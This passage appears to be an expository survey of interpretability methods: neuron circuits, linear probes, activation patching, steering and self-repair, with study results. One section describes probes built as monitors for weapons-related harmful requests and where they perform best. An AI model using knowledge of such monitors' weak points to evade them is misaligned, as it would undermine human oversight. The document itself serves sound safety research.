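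Many of the neurons make sense for the task. At the subject, the most important ones are mainly in the middle layers and include one that is positive for plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, they are mainly in the late layers, and several respond to verb forms. But a small set of neurons can have many connections. When the researchers selected connections instead of neurons, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

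### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model presumably has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders had found features for these steps in a different model.

After the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand, the tracing method found 257 others with large contributions. The researchers then picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test each group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made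 the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

Changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This worked for most of 50 questions of the same kind.

These tests are good evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer, but weaker evidence that the six groups describe the whole computation, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions and left out more than 200 others. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better descriptions and a principled way to group neurons, and say their code could be more efficient. A follow-up project automates much of this work.

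### Probes for harmful intent

A monitor for harmful requests has to classify texts correctly, and it can use any number of coordinates to do so. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to detect requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. At each token, a probe received either the residual stream, the attention outputs or the MLP outputs from all layers.

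The chemical test set had 895 harmful examples, taken from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers out of a model. Its harmless examples were mostly questions about chemistry and other sciences that used much of the same vocabulary. One biology test set combined about 7,000 harmful exchanges with 11,000 ordinary chats, and another contained only conversations about biology.

A monitor on a busy service must raise few false alarms, so He and colleagues measured detection at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. They put these rates on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. A probe that catches 60% of harmful requests throughout the lower range and 90% throughout the higher one would score 75%, compared with 87% on a linear scale, where the higher range is ten times as wide.

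| Topic | Model | Best place to read | Lead over the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP output | 12.0 points |
| Chemistry | Qwen3 8B | MLP output | 6.6 points |
| Chemistry | Gemma 2 9B | MLP output | 10.9 points |
| Biology | Llama 3.1 8B | Attention output | 1.5 points |
| Biology | Qwen3 8B | MLP output | 3.6 points |
| Biology | Gemma 2 9B | Attention output | 2.4 points |

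Other kinds of probe also did 7 to 12 points better on the chemical tests when they read attention or MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. He and colleagues' conclusion that the residual stream consistently underperforms is too strong for biology. On the biology tests with Llama, the attention output beat the MLP output by up to 3.5 points but the residual stream by only 1.5, so the residual stream apparently came second. That 1.5-point lead may also be noise, since repeated runs with Llama on the chemical tests had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

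The large gap in chemistry is surprising, because a linear probe that reads the stream in every layer can subtract each layer's vector from the next to get the sum of the attention and MLP outputs. Much of the same information must therefore be available in the stream, and the gap probably has more to do with what a probe learns easily. Each block adds a fairly small vector to an otherwise unchanged stream, and a probe trained on a limited number of examples may not learn to isolate the addition.

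### The same stream, normalized

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared eight points in each layer of nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. For each text, they averaged the vectors of all tokens except special ones such as the start marker. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages.

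| Where the classifier reads | Accuracy with Llama 3 8B | Average gain over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the last layer | 59.9% | |
| Residual stream at 60% of the model's depth | 61.3% | 0.5 points |
| Normalized input to the MLP at 60% depth | 62.3% | 2.4 points |

The normalized input to the MLP was the best kind of vector to read in eight of the nine models. The residual stream at the end of a layer was never the best. But the MLP's input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, taken between the attention and MLP blocks, so this result is little evidence that the useful information is outside the stream.

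One likely reason for the gain is that normalizing before averaging over tokens limits the influence of tokens with massive activations. Even without the start marker, a few such tokens can dominate the average. For two tokens with the vectors (100, 0) and (1, 1), normalizing first changes the average from (50.5, 0.5) to about (1.21, 0.5) if all learned weights are 1.

Odonnat and colleagues picked the 60% depth after seeing the test results, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new tasks. The ranking also depends on the kind of model. In 15 models that process images, neuron activations were the best choice in 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset.

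### Reading and changing four points in each layer

Probing and intervening can be compared directly if a study does both at the same points. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had Gemma 2 9B play a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. The prompt added either that picking 3 would cause pain or that picking 2 would bring pleasure, and it gave the intensity. The researchers recorded four points in each of the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. They then trained linear probes at the last token of the prompt:

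| Point | Pain or pleasure (AUC) | Intensity of pain (R²) | Intensity of pleasure (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Residual stream after the layer | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

R² is the share of the variation in intensity that the probe explains, and each figure comes from the best layer. Probes at all four points distinguished pain from pleasure perfectly from the first or second layer, which is not very impressive because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure". Intensity was easier to read from the attention and MLP outputs, but the researchers scored their probes on the prompts used to train them. A probe that reads thousands of coordinates can fit a small set of prompts very well by chance, so the differences in R² may not hold for new prompts. When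 the researchers also searched the four tokens before the last one, the residual stream's best score for pleasure rose to 0.81, close to the 0.87 for the attention output.

They subtracted the average vector for pain from the average vector for pleasure at a given point and added the resulting direction at different strengths. They measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which was normally 1.25. Adding the direction to the attention output of layer 14 (counting from 0) raised this difference by up to 2.00 and lowered it by up to 2.19. Adding it to the residual stream after layer 15 raised the difference by up to 0.94 and lowered it by up to 1.56. In the residual stream after layer 14, the strongest additions raised it by 1.19 and lowered it by 1.03.

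The model adds the attention output to the residual stream, so adding a vector to the attention output has the same effect as adding it to the stream just before the MLP. (Gemma 2 normalizes a block's output before adding it, so this is true only for a hook placed after that step.) The experiment therefore compared slightly different points in the stream, each with its own direction, rather than two separate routes to the answer. Its results seem to favor intervening on the attention output, but they don't clearly show that it is the better place.

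The direction also had little effect at low strengths, and it had the opposite effect after layer 13. Removing it from the stream after layer 15 changed the difference by only 0.125. So the model represents the distinction at all four points, but these interventions give little evidence that it relies on this direction at any one of them. Bianco and Shiller don't take their results as evidence that the model feels anything.

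Some points can also tolerate stronger changes than others. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026), a small Gemma model wrote tests for computer programs. Strong changes to the attention heads' mixed values still worked. Moderate changes at the MLP output could improve correctness, but strong ones were more likely to ruin the generated text.

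### A result that favours the residual stream

Few comparisons favour the residual stream, and the clearest one that does is only part of a study. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then used the probes' directions to make the model respond more safely to 100 harmful prompts. Without this intervention, 89% of its responses were safe.

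| Measure | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on held-out examples | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Probe accuracy on other datasets | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Safe responses after removing all 55 directions | 91% | 94% |
| Safe responses with the best intervention | 100% | 94% |

Removing the directions worked better in the residual stream than in the attention output. This may be because removing a direction from an attention output affects only what that block adds, while removing it from the stream also removes what all the earlier blocks added along it. But the difference was only three responses out of 100, and the best results came from pushing the attention output away from a single harmful direction. The study is therefore weak evidence for intervening on the stream, and only when the intervention is removing directions.

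### Why the rankings differ

A small circuit, an accurate probe and an effective intervention are different goals, so they can favour different points. The size of a circuit depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream could turn a circuit of one coordinate into one of thousands, but a linear probe with its weights rotated to match would make the same predictions. This is why neurons have such an advantage in the agreement study but may not have one in a probing study.

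The neuron with the output vector (1, 1, 1, 1) shows that meeting one of the three goals doesn't guarantee meeting the others. This neuron is the smallest circuit for the subject's number, but a probe on the MLP output can do equally well because it can use all four coordinates together. A probe on the residual stream may do worse if other blocks have written large, unrelated values into the same coordinates. If the only later block that matters reads the direction (1, −1, 0, 0), changing the neuron has no effect, because the dot product of the two vectors is zero.

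*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports a similar result for attention heads. The best probe on a Llama head was right on 78.5% of validation examples, but changing the heads selected by the probes did not improve the target behaviour. In the Gemma game, by contrast, Bianco and Shiller produced a large effect by adding the direction that separates "2" from "3" in the unembedding matrix. This shifted the logit difference by 50 to 59 points, far more than the direction for pain and pleasure did. The unembedding matrix converts that direction into a logit difference whatever the prompt is about, so the shift reveals nothing about how the model handles pain and pleasure.

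No single point is best for everything, but some are clearly better suited to particular questions:

| Question | What to record | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What information has reached this token? | The residual stream in several layers | A few huge vectors can dominate an average, so normalize first |
| Which unspoken words is the model working with? | The residual stream, read through a lens | A concept can be present without appearing as a word |
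| What did this block add? | The attention output or MLP output | A later block may remove it |
| Where could a head have got its information? | The attention weights | Sinks get large weights but usually contribute little |
| Why did the head attend to that token? | Queries and keys, after rotation | A weight also depends on the scores of competing tokens |
| What did the head move? | Its weighted values, multiplied by its slice of $W_O$ | Other heads may cancel it |
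| Which few units produce this answer? | Neuron activations, or SAE or transcoder features | Both signs matter, and a few units can have many connections |
| How strongly does a vector affect the next block? | The normalization scale, along with the vector | The scale changes if a large term is removed |
| Does this text have a certain property? | Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the normalized stream | The best point varies with the topic and the model, so compare them on new texts |
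| Where would a change alter the behaviour? | Several points, each changed at several strengths | The point with the best probe may not be the best place to intervene |

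## When a recorded quantity is part of the computation

Suppose a probe reads the residual stream in a middle layer and correctly predicts whether a sentence is in the past tense. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses tense at that point, but the argument has three steps:

1. A probe can predict the property from the activation.
2. So the model represents the property.
3. So the model uses the property to compute its output.

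Neither conclusion necessarily follows. Even the opening statement needs care, because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the activation.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is also a trained model, so one that labels parts of speech could memorize that "walk" is a verb and use the activation only to identify the word.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. The probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and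 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 96% and 71% has a selectivity of 25. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on parts of speech than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Control tasks also have problems. A control task gives a word the same label everywhere, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that this can make the task trivial and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% accuracy on random labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. Instead of using control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the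 bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, so that a more complicated probe adds to the count.

Controls are more informative when they reproduce a specific shortcut that the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The control probes therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

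An untrained model is another useful control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a sentiment probe using 300 sentences from film reviews did better than chance on a BERT model with random weights. Random weights scramble the input but keep much of the information in it.

### What word statistics already contain

According to Barez and colleagues, high selectivity indicates that the activation encodes the property. But an activation could contain a city's location either because the model has something like a map or because the activation reflects which words tend to appear near the city's name.

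In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2 that predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, and they took the results as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, so no network processed the name.

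The data were Gurnee and Tegmark's own, with 39,585 places and 37,539 people. Static embeddings explained 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% in year of death. Barenholtz also tried vectors that each belong to one Wikipedia article, so that two towns with the same name have different vectors. The table covers the held-out items that have such a vector:

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
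|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

This works even if no word near a place's name states a coordinate. The vectors of eastern places are closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the vectors of western places are closer to those of the names of American universities such as Purdue.

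Most of the accuracy comes from getting the country or century right. Guessing the average location of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude, which is higher than Llama's. Within countries, Llama's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitude. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, every probe predicted places on that continent worse than a constant guess would have.

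Similarly, Barenholtz found that word vectors matched 41% to 51% of short stories to the correct emotion out of 12 (chance is about 8%), although the writer had been told not to name the emotion. High decoding accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a map, a timeline or an emotional state, unless it clearly exceeds the accuracy that word associations can provide.

Defenders of the decoding results can reasonably reply that, in Barenholtz's own figures, Llama's median error is less than a third of that of the article vectors. The vectors do worse even though they are already matched to the right entity, which Llama has to identify from the name, and even though they come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

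Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that was linearly predictable from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the probe's predictions had correlations of 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude. These fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what static word vectors could predict. So the activations contain a fair amount of information about location that neither the country nor these word vectors account for.

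A model could plausibly build a real representation of geography from word associations, since text is all it has to learn from, but the probes do not show that such a representation exists. Barenholtz does not claim that models lack world models, and tested no model with more than seven billion weights. A better test would use places whose described location conflicts with what their names suggest.

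### Replacing the activation

Even if a model's activations do contain a map, the model might not use it to produce a given answer. Researchers test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Swapping "spider" for "ant" and scaling the "Texas" neurons were both experiments of this kind.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation carried something sufficient to change the city.

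One can also start from the Eiffel Tower run and damage it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for the Eiffel Tower, 4 for the Colosseum and 5 on average over landmarks. In the Eiffel Tower run, let the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" be $1 + 2(v-5)$, where $v$ is the activation and the 1 comes from other parts of the model:

| Replacement | Activation | Lead of "Paris" | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
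| None | 6 | 3 | |
| Mean over landmarks | 5 | 1 | Loss of what is specific to this landmark |
| Value from the Colosseum run | 4 | −1 | Effect of the difference between the two landmarks |
| Zero | 0 | −9 | Loss of the whole signal, including its usual level |

Zero ablation makes the neuron look far more important than the other replacements do. Most of the drop occurs because the rest of the model receives 0 from the neuron instead of its normal value of about 5. That part of the drop is unrelated to the Eiffel Tower.

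Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the activations on the two prompts and $m$ is their midpoint. The original value has a dose of 1 and the counterfactual value has a dose of −1. In the example, a value of zero has a dose of −5, far outside the range between the two prompts' values.

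The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in country, age and building material as well as city, so a successful patch between prompts about them does not show that the activation represented the city in particular. Prompt pairs that differ in only one respect, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", make the result easier to interpret.

### When other components compensate

When researchers remove one component, others can compensate, as some heads seemed to when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Aunt" with "Sally". GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads help write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times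 as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such self-repair in a seven-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit with the change in that logit after ablating the layer. For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When a layer near the middle of the model was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers contributed more than before, and MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less.

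Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In experiments, self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

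Part of this compensation comes from normalization, because removing a head often shrinks the scale that normalization divides by, which enlarges everything left in the stream. On tokens where a head's direct effect was large, this restored roughly 30% of that effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat only as a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of such tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Freezing the scale during the ablation prevents this.

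Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation for the rest. They think most compensating components were already opposing the signal before the ablation and simply have less to oppose afterwards. For a component $r$, they write its contribution to the answer as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

With $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed and +0.5 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models might think a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

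They tested this on true and false statements in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 18 accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Across the four models, the responses of 68 of 81 later directions reliably followed a straight line, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. The lines predicted responses at doses left out of the fit. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, but their task and measure differ from Rushing and Nanda's, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

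This is good evidence for one common mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism explains all self-repair. The researchers had chosen directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and three of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name task did not follow the rule.

Gong and colleagues point out that a perfectly dormant backup would look like an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. It identified the known backups in GPT-2 with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups (average AUC 0.40). The method requires knowing the main heads already.

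### A patch that opens a new path

Patching can also make a component look important when it normally isn't. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero for every input, so $h_3$ alone determines the output. If we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in the run with input 5. The patch produces this output without changing $h_3$, because it uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs to activate $h_2$.

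They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. The patches came from the same sentence with the names in the other order. In the table, 0% means no effect on the lead of the right name and 100% means the patch erased that lead on average:

| What the researchers patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
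|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| That direction, without the part the relevant later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing all the MLP's activations with those from the other sentence did not change the answer as intended, but replacing only their component along one direction did. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the down-projection ignores. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. They concluded that the MLP result was an illusion.

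Several developers of distributed alignment search disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that includes some of this variation need not be illusory. They applied the test to $h_3$ in the tiny network. After they removed the part that the output ignores, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seemed to reject the only unit that carries the input to the output.

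This example is less damaging than it looks. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining direction to length 1 before patching, and with rescaling the patch gives 5 again. The reply mentions the rescaling but says it should make the problem worse. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because a network with a single output reads only one direction. The tiny network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

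The reply's practical objections are stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the lead is significant for a single component, because several components usually contribute. In another experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably objected that such a direction may not generalize.

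Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), one of whom also co-wrote the reply, later examined the underlying worry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that common interventions often produce activations unlike any the model produces naturally. In one constructed example, adding the average difference between two classes changes the decision by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input. Such departures are harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore them, but the researchers have no general way to identify the harmful ones. A successful patch therefore shows that a change at that point can alter the answer. To argue that the model normally uses that route, one should also patch the whole component and check that the new activation stays within its natural range.

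### What more data can fix

A recording of one input cannot separate properties that occur together in that input. Recording more varied texts can fix this, and larger samples make probe scores more precise. Varied prompts can also expose a wrong explanation, as they did for some circuits in weight-sparse models.

Recordings of ordinary runs, however many, show what the model did, but not what it would have done with a different activation. In the tiny network, $h_1$ and $h_3$ both equal the input on every run, so recordings cannot show which one the output depends on. Setting each to zero in turn would show this. When components can replace one another, as in the task with Mary and John, researchers have to change several at once.

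*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes random error, which better sampling reduces, from cases where several incompatible explanations fit the same observations equally well. Better sampling does not help choose between these explanations. That requires different interventions or stricter limits on what counts as an explanation.

More data also cannot correct a poor choice of unit, though it may show that the chosen units explain little. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the two names in the attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8. Patching a trained direction in any single head produced the intended answer 0% of the time, and testing more prompts would only have made that result more certain. The two most important heads together reached less than 20%, while a direction in the whole layer's attention output reached about 48%.
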